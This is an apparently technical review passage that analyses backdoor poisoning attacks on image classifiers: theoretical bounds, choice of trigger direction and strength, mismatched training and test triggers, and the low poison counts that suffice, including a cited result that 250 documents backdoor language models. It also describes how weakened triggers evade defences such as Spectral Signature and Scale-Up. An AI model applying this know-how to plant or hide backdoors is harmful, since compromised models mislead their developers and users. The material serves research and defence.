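The same seven researchers made this precise a year later. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, consider two classes, 0 and 1, with 0 as the target class. The attacker picks a share π of the whole training set at random from both classes, adds the same trigger αv to each of these images and labels them all 0. Suppose the model then learns the best possible prediction for every point x. Since every poisoned image has the label 0, that prediction is

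P(class 1 at x) = P(class 1 at x in clean data) × (share of the training images at x that are clean)

If clean and triggered images never overlap, the last factor is 1 for every clean image and 0 for every triggered one. The model then classifies clean images correctly and always assigns triggered images to the target class. Where the two groups overlap, the model can't do both.

The theorem turns the overlap into limits on the model's error. In the simplest case, where the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and the ideal probability, they are

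error on clean images ≤ (ε + h) / (1 − π)

error on triggered images ≤ (ε + h) / π

Here ε is the model's error in learning the poisoned dataset, which normally shrinks as the dataset grows. The tail term h is the share of a class's clean images that lie more than α/4 from the class mean along v, using the class with the larger share. More data doesn't reduce h. A second theorem gives a lower bound, showing that some error remains even with unlimited data if clean images are common at about one trigger length from the class mean.

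The two divisors explain how the poison fraction matters when there is hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues put a very dark 2 × 2 patch (brightness 5 out of 255) in the corner of MNIST digits, where practically every clean image is black. The backdoor worked on 41% of triggered images when 0.1% of the training set was poisoned and on 92% when 1% was. Clean accuracy was still 98% with half of the training set poisoned, and it collapsed to 42% only when 99% was poisoned. These results roughly match the prediction that, with h close to zero, problems arise only when ε is divided by something very small.

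The direction v enters through h. If each class is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ,

h = 2 · P(Z > α / (4√(vᵀΣv)))

where Z is a standard normal variable. So the tail term depends on the trigger's length measured in standard deviations of the clean images along v.

For example, Wang and colleagues use two-dimensional data in one of their experiments, with classes centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each class has a variance of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically, so the standard deviations are 1.73 and 0.71. A trigger of length 5 makes the cut-off 1.25. About 47% of a class lies further than that from its mean horizontally, but only about 8% does vertically.

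With a poison fraction of 20%, the theorem's upper limit on the triggered error is about 0.39 + 5ε for the vertical trigger. For a horizontal trigger that moves images towards the target class, the limit is above 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore ranks the two directions but is far too loose to predict an ASR.

### How long the trigger has to be

For Gaussian classes, Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker should choose the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue, the direction in which clean images vary least. They show only that this choice gives the best bounds on the error, which doesn't guarantee the lowest error. The conclusion is still very likely right, because the upper and lower bounds are both best in the same direction.

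They also work out how long a trigger in that direction has to be. They count an attack as successful if, as the number of training images n grows, the poisoned model's errors on clean and on triggered images both shrink at least as fast as the error of a model trained on clean data. If the clean model's error shrinks as n^(−γ) and the smallest eigenvalue is λ, the proof gives two thresholds:

the attack succeeds if α² ≥ 32γλ · ln n

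the attack fails if α² is less than about 2γλ · ln n

The required trigger length therefore grows as √(ln n), and the proof determines it to within a factor of four. Going from a thousand images to a million doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be only 41% longer.

On a larger dataset, the attack has to meet a stricter standard because the clean model's error is lower, not because a fixed trigger works less well. The trigger's overlap with the clean images stays the same. The dependence on λ is more useful in practice, because a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a trigger only a tenth as long.

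If clean images don't vary at all along v, there is no overlap, and Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any length then succeeds. They use this to explain why invisible triggers work, and cite ISSBA as an example. ISSBA is a poor example because the theorem covers only a trigger that stays the same across images, and ISSBA's noise differs from image to image. ISSBA also did no better than the BadNets patch at low poison fractions in the BackdoorBench tests.

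Their experiments show that a trigger's length matters even in directions where clean images don't vary. They trained residual networks with 5% of the training set poisoned and varied the brightness of the trigger, which was a 2 × 2 corner patch on MNIST and a 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10.

| Patch brightness (0–255) | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, ASR | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
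| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

On MNIST, a patch of brightness 1 differs from every clean corner, so in theory it should be enough. But the network often confused clean and triggered digits, and clean accuracy fell to 82%. Li and Liu's faintest corner patch also failed on MNIST. The theorem applies to a learner that can separate any two groups of images, however close together, given enough data. A network trained by gradient descent for a limited time evidently needs a wider gap between the groups.

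The CIFAR-10 columns don't provide the same test of the effect of length. Wang and colleagues treat the patch's brightness as its magnitude, but they also say that the patch replaces the original pixels. On a black background, the patch's brightness equals the change it makes to the image. On a colour photograph, where a typical pixel has a brightness of around 120, a patch of brightness 1 changes the image more than a patch of brightness 30, yet the patch of brightness 1 had the lower ASR. One possible reason is that almost pure black corners are more common in photographs than evenly dark grey ones, which would be an effect of overlap and not of length.

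### Tests of direction

Wang and colleagues also used the two-dimensional data to test the effect of trigger direction. They drew 100 training points, poisoned 20% of them and fitted a kernel model. They tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line from the centre of class 0 to the centre of class 1, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Longer triggers reduced the errors on both clean and triggered points. The error on triggered points varied a lot with the angle and was lowest at 90°, the direction with the smallest variance.

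That agrees with the theory, but the narrow axis in this experiment is also perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and either property could explain the result. At 0°, the trigger moves class 0 points in among the clean class 1 points, and the attacker labels them 0, so the labels would conflict even if the variances were equal. The theorem gives no upper limit on the error there, because it requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the part of the class difference that lies along it, or 24 at 0° and about 17 at 45°. At 180°, the trigger pushes class 1 points towards the target class. With a trigger of length 5, a classifier trained on clean data would already assign about 88% of them to class 0, so most of the success at that angle would not come from a backdoor.

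A third axis would separate the two explanations. Suppose it has a variance of 3 and, like the narrow axis, is perpendicular to the class difference. For the best possible classifier, with 20% of the data poisoned, a trigger of length 5 along this wide axis would fail on about 15% of class 1 points, compared with less than 0.1% along the narrow axis. So variance has an effect separate from that of the angle, at least for an ideal learner on Gaussian data, though the published experiment doesn't isolate it.

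The evidence from real attacks is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared BadNets, WaNet, Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network. The two adaptive attacks are variants of the patch and the overlay that use different triggers in training and at test time, to keep the network's internal representations of triggered images close to those of clean ones. They plotted how far each trigger moved the images in each dimension of the data, divided by the standard deviation in that dimension. The three newer attacks produced larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets did, and Wang and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that these attacks are more effective.

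The comparison doesn't rank the attacks by ASR, so it can't show that those with larger relative changes worked better. In Abad and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could only alter data, WaNet did much worse than the patch. Part of the pattern also comes from dividing by the standard deviation, because a trigger that changes every dimension by the same amount has its largest relative change where the variance is lowest.

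Examining one dimension at a time can also hide the directions that matter. Each pixel varies a lot from photograph to photograph, but the difference between two neighbouring pixels varies very little. Plotting pixels individually would not reveal a trigger that exploits this small variation.

It is also unclear which variance should count in a deep network, since a direction with low variance in pixels needn't correspond to one with low variance inside the network. Wang and colleagues point out that x can be a representation instead of the image itself. But their theorem requires the trigger to shift every x by the same vector, and a fixed pattern of pixels generally shifts different representations by different amounts.

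### A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reach the same conclusion about direction by analysing a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights instead of an ideal learner. They calculate what this classifier learns when the number of images is comparable to the number of pixels. The classes are Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker takes images only from class −1, making up a share π of the whole training set, adds the trigger αv to each and changes its label to +1. The classifier gives each image x the score θᵀx and predicts +1 if the score is positive.

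The quantity of interest is vᵀθ, the amount that each unit of the trigger adds to the score. For the squared loss, and leaving out terms that vanish as the problem gets larger, Flynn and colleagues find that

vᵀθ = a·q·α / (b + c·q·α²), with q = vᵀ(rI + τΣ)⁻¹v

Here r is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The positive numbers a, b, c and τ depend on the data, the penalty or the poison fraction, but not on the trigger, so the trigger's direction matters only through q. At any fixed α, the formula increases with q. For an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, q is 1/(r + τλ), which is largest when λ is smallest, and no mixture of eigenvectors gives a larger q.

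Any weight the classifier puts on the trigger direction v also affects its scores on clean images. If clean images vary a lot along v, that weight makes their scores fluctuate and raises the loss, so training keeps it small. If they hardly vary along v, the classifier can put a large weight on it while barely increasing the loss. For squared loss, a trigger of the same size therefore influences the classifier more when clean images vary less along its direction.

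A larger vᵀθ isn't quite the same thing as a higher ASR, because a triggered image still contains evidence for its real class, and in these formulas that evidence also gets more weight as q grows. The gain is the larger of the two, however, at least if the attacker uses the same strength in training and at test time. (The next section covers what happens when the strengths differ.) In that case, combining the formulas gives the average score of a triggered image from the class −1:

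average score = (c·w − e) / (b + c·w), with w = α²q

where e is another positive number that doesn't depend on the trigger. The score rises steadily with w. The spread of the scores matters too, but in Flynn and colleagues' calculation for CIFAR-10 the trigger accounts for less than half a percent of their variance.

Two triggers along different eigenvectors have the same average effect if α²/(r + τλ) is the same for both, so the trigger length α needed for a given effect grows as √(r + τλ). In directions with high variance, this length is nearly proportional to √λ, the standard deviation of the clean images, as in the theorem of Wang and colleagues. In directions with very low variance, it depends mainly on the penalty r. Even where clean images don't vary at all, the trigger needs a minimum length, because the penalty limits how much weight the classifier can put on it. This minimum agrees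 better with the MNIST results than the claim that any length will do, and it fits Cinà and colleagues' finding that strong regularisation slows the learning of small triggers most.

The formula also implies that direction matters less for strong triggers. When w is large, the average score is close to 1 whatever the direction, so an experiment with a strong trigger could easily show no difference between a good direction and a bad one.

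The proof assumes that v is nearly perpendicular to the class mean μ and to Σμ, Σ²μ and so on. Flynn and colleagues justify this by noting that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The assumption is reasonable for an arbitrary patch but less safe when v is an eigenvector of Σ with one of the largest eigenvalues, because classes of photographs often differ in the same broad patterns of brightness and colour that vary across photographs in general.

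#### The sweep over eigenvectors

Flynn and colleagues also tested trigger direction on an 18-layer residual network, which they trained to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 with 5% of the whole training set poisoned. They used eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix as triggers, one at a time, with a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The attack worked best along the eigenvectors with low variance. They report the same pattern for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, which uses a linear model but not the squared loss.

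This is better evidence than the two-dimensional experiment because the trigger's length stays fixed, the images are real and the measured outcome is the ASR. The trigger was also weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a length of 0.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by only about 2 brightness levels out of 255. According to the formula above, direction should matter most for weak triggers, so the sweep probably shows a larger effect than it would with the strong triggers used in most benchmarks.

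The angle between each trigger and the class difference could still distort the comparison. Photographs of aeroplanes contain a lot of bright sky, and the eigenvectors with the most variance include broad patterns of brightness, so triggers along these eigenvectors probably resemble the difference between the classes. Depending on its sign, such a trigger could push an image towards or away from the target class even without poisoning. Comparing only eigenvectors that are nearly perpendicular to the class difference would reduce this distortion.

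### Do directions with high variance make triggers cheaper?

One recent paper appears to contradict all this. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, also analyse two Gaussian classes, and compare a linear classifier with a model that can learn one additional, quadratic feature. For triggers with no overlap with the class difference, they find that the strength needed for a given ASR is proportional to 1/T in both cases, where

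T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

They write that T is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data vary, and that a trigger in a high-variance direction therefore makes the attack easier.

Seddik and Seddik's own formula implies the opposite. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance λ, then Σ⁻¹v = v/λ, so T = 1/√λ. High variance therefore makes T small and the required trigger long. With the variances from the two-dimensional example, T is 0.58 along the wide axis and 1.41 along the narrow one, so the wide axis needs a trigger about 2.4 times as long. The mistake seems to come from misinterpreting whitening, which divides each direction by the standard deviation of the data along it. Whitening shrinks a trigger in a wide direction, but Seddik and Seddik describe such a trigger as already large after whitening.

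The theorem is unaffected, and it agrees with the other two theories once T is read correctly. The mistake is easy to make. In their proof, Wang and colleagues say that the attacker should minimise vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which would select the widest direction, but their error limits call for maximising it. They still name the right eigenvector.

The mix-up matters more for Seddik and Seddik's experiments. To imitate a stealthy attacker, they used the eigenvector with the highest variance as the trigger on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. This trigger may well be hard to notice, since it looks like ordinary variation. But by their formula, ignoring any overlap with the class difference, this direction needs the strongest trigger. The trigger strengths they report are therefore much higher than an attacker who could choose any direction would need.

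T can't exceed 100 because Seddik and Seddik add 10⁻⁴ to the variance in every direction. A corner pixel that is black in every digit would reach that maximum, so a trigger there would need to be only a hundredth as long as one in a direction with a variance of 1.

The main comparison, between models that learn a feature and models that don't, still holds because the factor 1/T is the same for both. But the experiments used only one direction per dataset, so they can't show how the ASR depends on direction. The main test of the formulas also used artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance as the images, so it doesn't show that T works as a measure for real photographs.

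### Triggers that mix directions

Most triggers, such as patches and overlays, are mixtures of many eigenvectors, so it matters how a theory measures variance. Wang and colleagues' tail term uses vᵀΣv, which averages the variances, so the components with the largest variance dominate. T uses Σ⁻¹, which averages the inverses of the variances, so the components with the smallest variance dominate.

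The variance vᵀΣv alone can make a trigger seem far less distinctive than it is to a classifier. Suppose 90% of a trigger's squared length lies in a direction with a variance of 100 and 10% in a direction with a variance of 0.01. Then vᵀΣv is about 90, which suggests a weak trigger, but T² is about 10, the same as for a trigger that lies entirely in a direction with a variance of 0.1. T is the better guide here because a classifier can ignore the high-variance component and respond only to the low-variance one. The q of Flynn and colleagues behaves much like T², except that the penalty limits how much the lowest-variance components can contribute.

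This may explain why scattering the pixels of a patch helped. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. In a solid square, most pixels resemble their neighbours, and only the edges are unusual. When the nine pixels are spread out, each one contrasts with the pixels around it, and clean images vary little in that kind of contrast. The scattered trigger should therefore have a larger T.

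Even the plain variance is probably lower along the scattered trigger than along the square. If the correlation between pixels is 0.9 within the square and 0.3 between scattered positions, vᵀΣv falls from 8.2 to 3.4 times the variance of a single pixel. If the required length is proportional to the standard deviation, it would then fall by about 36%. These correlations are illustrative, and Pang and colleagues didn't measure the variance along either trigger.

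Another possible explanation is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so a filter that responds to an isolated dot would respond nine times to the scattered trigger. Researchers could test this by keeping the nine dots isolated but placing them where clean images vary more or less. If the ASR followed the variance, the geometrical explanation would be favoured, and if it stayed the same, the repeated filter response would be the more likely cause.

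## Training with a stronger trigger than the test allows

An attacker can often use a much stronger trigger in the training set than at test time. A sticky note on a real stop sign has to be small enough that nobody removes it, but the attacker can edit a note of any size and colour into the training photographs. Flynn and colleagues found that if the test trigger stays the same, the ASR rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks and then falls, while clean accuracy keeps rising.

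### The peak in the linear model

The result comes from the same model as in the last section, with two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and an attacker who adds αv to images of class −1 and relabels them +1. Here α is the trigger's strength during training and α_test is its strength at test time.

The last section used a short form of the squared-loss formula for h = vᵀθ, the alignment of the weights with the trigger. With its constants written out, the formula is

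h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where

A = πτq · (1 + 2(1 − π)τm)

B = 1 + τm

C = πτq · (1 + (1 − π)τm)

As before, q = vᵀ(rI + τΣ)⁻¹v, which is larger when clean images vary less along the trigger direction. The matching quantity for the class mean, m = μᵀ(rI + τΣ)⁻¹μ, is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when there are far more images than pixels. None of these depends on α.

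h grows in proportion to α when α is small, because the term Cα² is negligible, and shrinks like 1/α when α is large, because that term dominates. Its only peak is at α² = B/C.

The ASR also depends on how strongly the classifier responds to the real content of the image. That response is k = μᵀθ, the alignment of the weights with the class mean:

k(α) = (τ(1 − 2π)m + π(1 − π)τ²mqα²) / (B + Cα²)

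Triggered images from class −1 have an average score of α_test·h − k. The ASR is Φ((α_test·h − k)/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The ASR exceeds 50% when the average score is positive.

Suppose τm = τq = 1 and the attacker poisons 5% of the training set. Then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, and the alignment peaks near α = 4.5.

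| Training strength α | Alignment h | Average score at test strength 3 | Average score at test strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.24 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | +0.02 | +0.27 |
| 10 | 0.12 | −0.11 | +0.75 |
| 20 | 0.07 | −0.27 | +0.93 |

When the test trigger has strength 3, only the model trained near the peak assigns the average triggered image to the target class. Training at strength 10 works about as badly as training at strength 2.

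The ASR peaks slightly earlier than the alignment because k rises with α. If we ignore changes in σ, the best training strength is 3.6 for a test strength of 0.5 and 4.5 for a test strength of 10. So the theory predicts that the best training strength hardly depends on the test strength, and later experiments can test this.

With 1% poison instead of 5%, the peak moves to about α = 10 and its height drops from 0.16 to 0.07. For small poison fractions the peak is at roughly 1/√(πτq), so an attacker with fewer poisoned images needs a stronger training trigger to reach it. A direction with low variance has a higher peak at a smaller α. More poison usually increases the alignment, but Flynn and colleagues show that more poison can reduce the alignment when the trigger is very strong. In the example, this happens at 20% poison once α exceeds about 10.

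### Why a very strong trigger has less influence

With the squared loss, training pushes the score of every poisoned image towards +1. In the example with a very strong trigger, the image's real content contributes about −0.49, so the trigger has to contribute about 1.49. A trigger of strength 20 needs an alignment of only 0.074 to do this, close to the 0.071 that the formula gives. Training stops increasing the alignment once the poisoned images fit their labels. But at that alignment, a test trigger of strength 3 adds only 0.21 to the score, too little to outweigh the real content.

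Weak training triggers fail because the classifier would need a large weight along v to fit the poisoned images. A large weight would increase the weight penalty, and it would also raise the loss on clean images because they vary naturally along v.

The logistic loss, which is closer to what developers use for neural networks, has no target score. Each image changes the weights less as the classifier becomes more confident in that image's label. A very strong trigger makes the classifier confident about the poisoned images while h is still small, and those images then have almost no influence on the rest of training. For this loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment reaches its maximum at a finite α and eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. They prove that there is only one peak for the squared loss, but not for the logistic loss.

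With unlimited data, as the training trigger gets stronger, the classifier approaches the one it would have learned without the poisoned images. It still assigns images with the full-strength training trigger to the target class, because even a tiny alignment between the classifier and the trigger is enough when the trigger strength α is huge.

### Why clean accuracy rises

At α = 0 there is no trigger, so the attack only mislabels some images of class −1. These images pull the weights away from the real difference between the classes. As the trigger gets stronger, the classifier can use it to fit the false labels, and the mislabelled images pull the weights away less. In the example, k rises from 0.45 to about 0.49.

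A larger k doesn't necessarily make the classifier more accurate. If all the weights double, every score doubles and no prediction changes. The formula for clean accuracy, without the trigger's very small contribution, shows what else matters:

clean accuracy = Φ(k / √(s·k² + ζ))

The term s·k² is the variance from natural differences between images along the direction the classifier has learned for the classes, and ζ is the noise it picks up by fitting a limited number of images. Without ζ, k would cancel out and clean accuracy would stay constant, but when ζ is present, a larger k makes the real signal stronger relative to the noise. Because ζ grows with the ratio of pixels to images, a theory that assumes unlimited data does not include this effect.

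For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, each image has 3,072 colour values and there are about 9,600 training images, a ratio of 0.32. Flynn and colleagues calculate that ζ accounts for 19.7% of the variance of the scores and natural variation along the class direction for 79.9%. (They give the poison fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another.)

These shares imply a small gain. If ζ is a fifth of the variance, the 8% rise in k from the example increases the ratio inside Φ by about 1.6%. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy would improve to about 80.4%.

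### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Flynn and colleagues tested the prediction on the same aeroplanes and cars, poisoning 5% of the training set. The trigger brightened a 2 × 2 patch in the top-left corner. They tried 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5, and used a test strength of 0.5 in the main experiments. That test trigger raises each colour value in the patch by about 37 levels out of 255, while the strongest training trigger raises it by about 110. The strengths are smaller than in the worked example because pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

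They first used logistic regression. As the training strength increased, the ASR rose, peaked and then fell, while clean accuracy rose throughout. They repeated the experiment on artificial Gaussian images with the same class means and covariance as the photographs, and the results closely matched both those from the photographs and the theoretical curves. The theory's assumption of Gaussian classes therefore seems to introduce little error here, at least for a linear classifier.

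An 18-layer residual network showed the same rise and fall in ASR and the same rise in clean accuracy over 25 runs. This is more informative than the logistic regression, because the proofs don't cover deep networks. But the result covers only one kind of trigger on one pair of classes, and in the main experiments the training trigger was at most three times as strong as the test trigger. Flynn and colleagues also repeated both experiments at other test strengths, to check that the shape of the ASR curve didn't depend on using 0.5.

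### When a larger trigger does work better

In the patch-brightness tests by Wang and colleagues, the brightest patch had the highest attack success rate. This doesn't contradict the finite peak, because they define an attack as using the same trigger for training and testing, so changing the patch's brightness changes the trigger's strength in both.

When the training and test strengths are equal, the trigger contributes α·h(α) = Aα²/(B + Cα²) to the score, which rises with α toward its limit, A/C. The alignment still falls after its peak, but the increase in test strength more than makes up for it. In the last column of the table above, the average score keeps rising even though the alignment at α = 20 is no higher than at α = 1.

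Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already derived both patterns from a simpler model, in which the trigger is equally strong in training and testing and clean images contain no information about their labels. With more images than pixels and a very small penalty, the response to the trigger is proportional to πα²/(1 + πα²), which always increases with α. The alignment is proportional to πα/(1 + πα²), which peaks at a trigger strength of α = 1/√π. That is about 4.5 when 5% of the images are poisoned and 10 when 1% are, almost exactly as in the worked example.

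Clean accuracy also rose with brightness in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the gain was probably too large for the noise term to explain. The overlap between clean and faintly triggered images explains it better.

### Mismatched strengths in seven attacks

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models at a range of trigger intensities for each of seven attacks and tested each model at every intensity in the range. They varied the opacity of a square patch or the size of a small picture for BadNets, the opacity of the overlay for Blended, the amplitude of the stripes for SIG and the amount of warping for WaNet. The other three attacks use compression artefacts, reduced colour depth and photo filters as triggers.

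The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and photographs of faces, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, or 10% for the faces. The table shows some of the results for the square patch on CIFAR-10, where an ASR of about 10% means the attack has failed.

| Training opacity | ASR at test opacity 0.3 | ASR at test opacity 0.4 | ASR at test opacity 0.5 | ASR at test opacity 1.0 | ASR at equal opacities |
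|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 99.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 14.4% | 53.8% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 15.7% | 46.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In each column for a test opacity of 0.3 to 0.5, the ASR rises and then falls with increasing training opacity, as the theory predicts. In the last column, where the training and test opacities change together, the ASR rises and stays near 100%. The experiment therefore shows both the finite peak and the pattern in which a larger trigger works better.

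After the peak, the ASR drops to about 50% when the test opacity is half the training opacity. It was 46.5% for models trained at 1.0 and tested at 0.5, and 53.8% for models trained at 0.8 and tested at 0.4. The linear model gives a similar figure when the training trigger is strong and the classes are easy to separate. Clean images of class −1 then score about −1 and poisoned images about +1, so a trigger at half strength brings the score to about 0, where the prediction changes.

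#### Does the best training strength follow the test strength?

Lin and colleagues conclude that the ASR peaks when the training intensity roughly matches the test intensity. Their CIFAR-10 results for opacity don't really support this. A training opacity of 0.3 was best or tied for best at every test opacity from 0.2 to 1.0. This agrees better with the linear theory, in which the best training strength hardly depends on the test strength. The evidence is limited because many of the results are close to 100%, so several training opacities are almost equally good.

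The best patch size for training did match the test size. When Lin and colleagues used a small picture of a bomb as the trigger on CIFAR-10, test patches 4, 5, 6 and 7 pixels wide each worked best on the model trained with a patch of the same width. Resizing a patch changes which pixels it covers, so it changes the trigger direction v as well as the strength. The linear theory's prediction assumes a fixed direction, so it doesn't apply here.

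Resizing also explains most exceptions to another prediction, that a stronger test trigger always raises the ASR. On photographs of faces, a model trained with a flower patch 8 pixels wide had an ASR of 99.8% at that width but only 37.2% at 12 pixels. Lin and colleagues attribute such failures to the small overlap between the two patches. WaNet's ASR also went up and down as the warping increased, but it rose overall.

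Measurements of neuron activations support the alignment explanation. Lin and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in the backdoor and found that a stronger test trigger made these neurons' activations on triggered images easier to separate from those on clean images. Training with a stronger trigger made the activations harder to separate at a given test strength, much as a fall in h would.

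Weaker training triggers generally gave lower clean accuracy, which also agrees with the theory, but the loss stayed below two percentage points. The pattern in ASR held for seven other architectures, including three vision transformers. It also held in tests with real stickers, which worked when they were larger than the training trigger and failed when they were smaller.

#### Where networks differ from the linear model

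The rise before the peak is much more abrupt in the network than in the formula. At a test opacity of 0.4, increasing the training opacity from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the ASR from 19.5% to 99.8%. In the linear model, making the trigger 50% stronger increases the alignment by at most about 50%. The network seems to have mostly failed to learn the faintest patch, since even a fully opaque test patch reached an ASR of only 25.9%. This fits Li and Liu's race between trigger and objects better than it fits a classifier with fixed features. Lin and colleagues warn that results for weak triggers can fluctuate because training is unstable, so the exact threshold may not mean much.

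The results of training with mixed opacities conflict more clearly with the linear model. On CIFAR-10, the best attack trained at a single opacity had an ASR of 10.6% at its worst test opacity. Training with a mixture of opacities 0.1 and 1.0 gave a worst-case ASR of 92.8%. In the linear model, a mixture can't give a higher alignment than the best single strength, because for a given average of α² the alignment is highest when every poisoned image has the same α. A network may benefit from a mixture because the strong triggers help it learn to detect the patch and the weak ones train it to respond to faint versions. Lin and colleagues' experiments don't test this explanation directly.

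#### What a mismatch does to defences

The strength of the training trigger also affects which defences work. Weaker triggers are harder to find in a dataset. Spectral Signature, a defence that searches for poisoned training images, found 98.6% of them in the standard attack with the square patch, but only 12.8% when the attacker weakened the patch in training. The attacker kept the ASR at 96.5% by using a stronger patch at test time.

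However, a backdoor trained with a fainter trigger can be easier to find in the finished model, because it responds to a wider range of triggers. FeatureRE, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a model, detected backdoors trained at trigger opacities of 0.4 and 0.5 but classified models trained at 1.0 as clean.

Attackers can also weaken only the test trigger. For a model trained at full opacity, reducing the test opacity from 1.0 to 0.7 lowered the ASR from 99.7% to 91.6%. Scale-Up, which screens images as they reach the model, was much worse at detecting the fainter trigger. The probability that it ranked a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one fell from 96% to 62% (guessing would give 50%).

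## How few poisoned images are enough

An attacker who can poison only a few training images can compensate with a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculated the required increase for two versions of a small classifier, one with fixed features and one with a feature adapted to the poisoned data. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger has to be ten times as strong with fixed features, but only about three times as strong with the adapted feature.

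Seddik and Seddik asked whether feature learning could explain why poisoning a tiny fraction of the training data is enough. Their motivation came from research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

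### A classifier with one adaptable feature

The data are again two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The attacker adds the trigger αv to a share π of the images in the non-target class and changes their labels to the target class. In this section π is a share of the non-target class only, so π = 0.01 means 0.5% of the whole training set. The trigger has the same strength in training and at test time.

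The classifier, which Seddik and Seddik call a quadratic neuron, gives each image the score

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

and assigns it to the target class if the score is positive. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier and c is a constant. The middle term measures how far the image lies along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. Training chooses w, β and c by least squares, with +1 as the label of the target class and −1 as the label of the other.

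In the version with fixed features, β is zero and only the linear classifier remains. Adding a squared feature with a random direction u would make little difference, because a random direction in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image typically has about 2% of the largest possible overlap with the trigger. In the other version, u is the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger relative to the natural variation of clean images. Seddik and Seddik choose this direction, so training only determines how much the classifier uses it.

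### How the poison creates a detector

Let t be an image's position along u, measured in standard deviations of the clean images. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, clean images of both classes have t around 0. Triggered images have t around A = αT, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) as before.

Least squares gives a feature more weight the more closely it varies with the label. A share π of the source class has t near A and carries the target label, so the linear classifier's weight on t is proportional to πA. A triggered test image also has t near A, so the trigger adds an amount proportional to πA² to its score.

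For the squared feature, the same two steps give a much larger result. The poisoned images have t² near A², so β is proportional to πA². For a triggered test image, β is multiplied by t², which is also near A², so the trigger adds an amount proportional to πA⁴.

Without poison, β is zero, because t² has the same distribution in both clean classes and can't help tell them apart. The poison alone turns this feature into a trigger detector. The detector hardly affects clean images, since an image one standard deviation from the centre has t² = 1, while a triggered image with t = 6 has t² = 36. Squaring also removes the sign, so the detector should respond almost as strongly to the negative of the trigger as to the trigger, which would be easy to test in a real network.

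### The two laws

As in the previous section, the score stops growing this fast once the poisoned images fit their labels. Seddik and Seddik calculate where the growth levels off. When the poison fraction is small and the trigger is strong,

fixed features: ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e₂/(e₂ + 2)), with e₂ = πα²T²

adapted feature: ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e₄/(e₄ + 4)), with e₄ = πα⁴T⁴

Here S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) measures how far apart the classes are. Clean accuracy is Φ(S), and the poison changes it only by a term of order π². At small poison fractions, one clean class gains the accuracy that the other loses.

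To keep the ASR the same at a smaller π, the attacker has to keep e₂ or e₄ the same. With fixed features, the required α is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2), and with the adapted feature it is proportional to π^(−1/4). Solving for α at a desired success rate a gives

fixed features: α = (1/T) · (2κ/((1 − κ)π))^(1/2)

adapted feature: α = (1/T) · (4κ/((1 − κ)π))^(1/4)

where κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²).

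If S = 1.5 (a clean accuracy of 93%), T = 1 and the desired ASR is 90%, then κ is about 0.76 and the required strengths are as follows.

| Share of the source class poisoned | Strength needed with fixed features | Strength needed with the adapted feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

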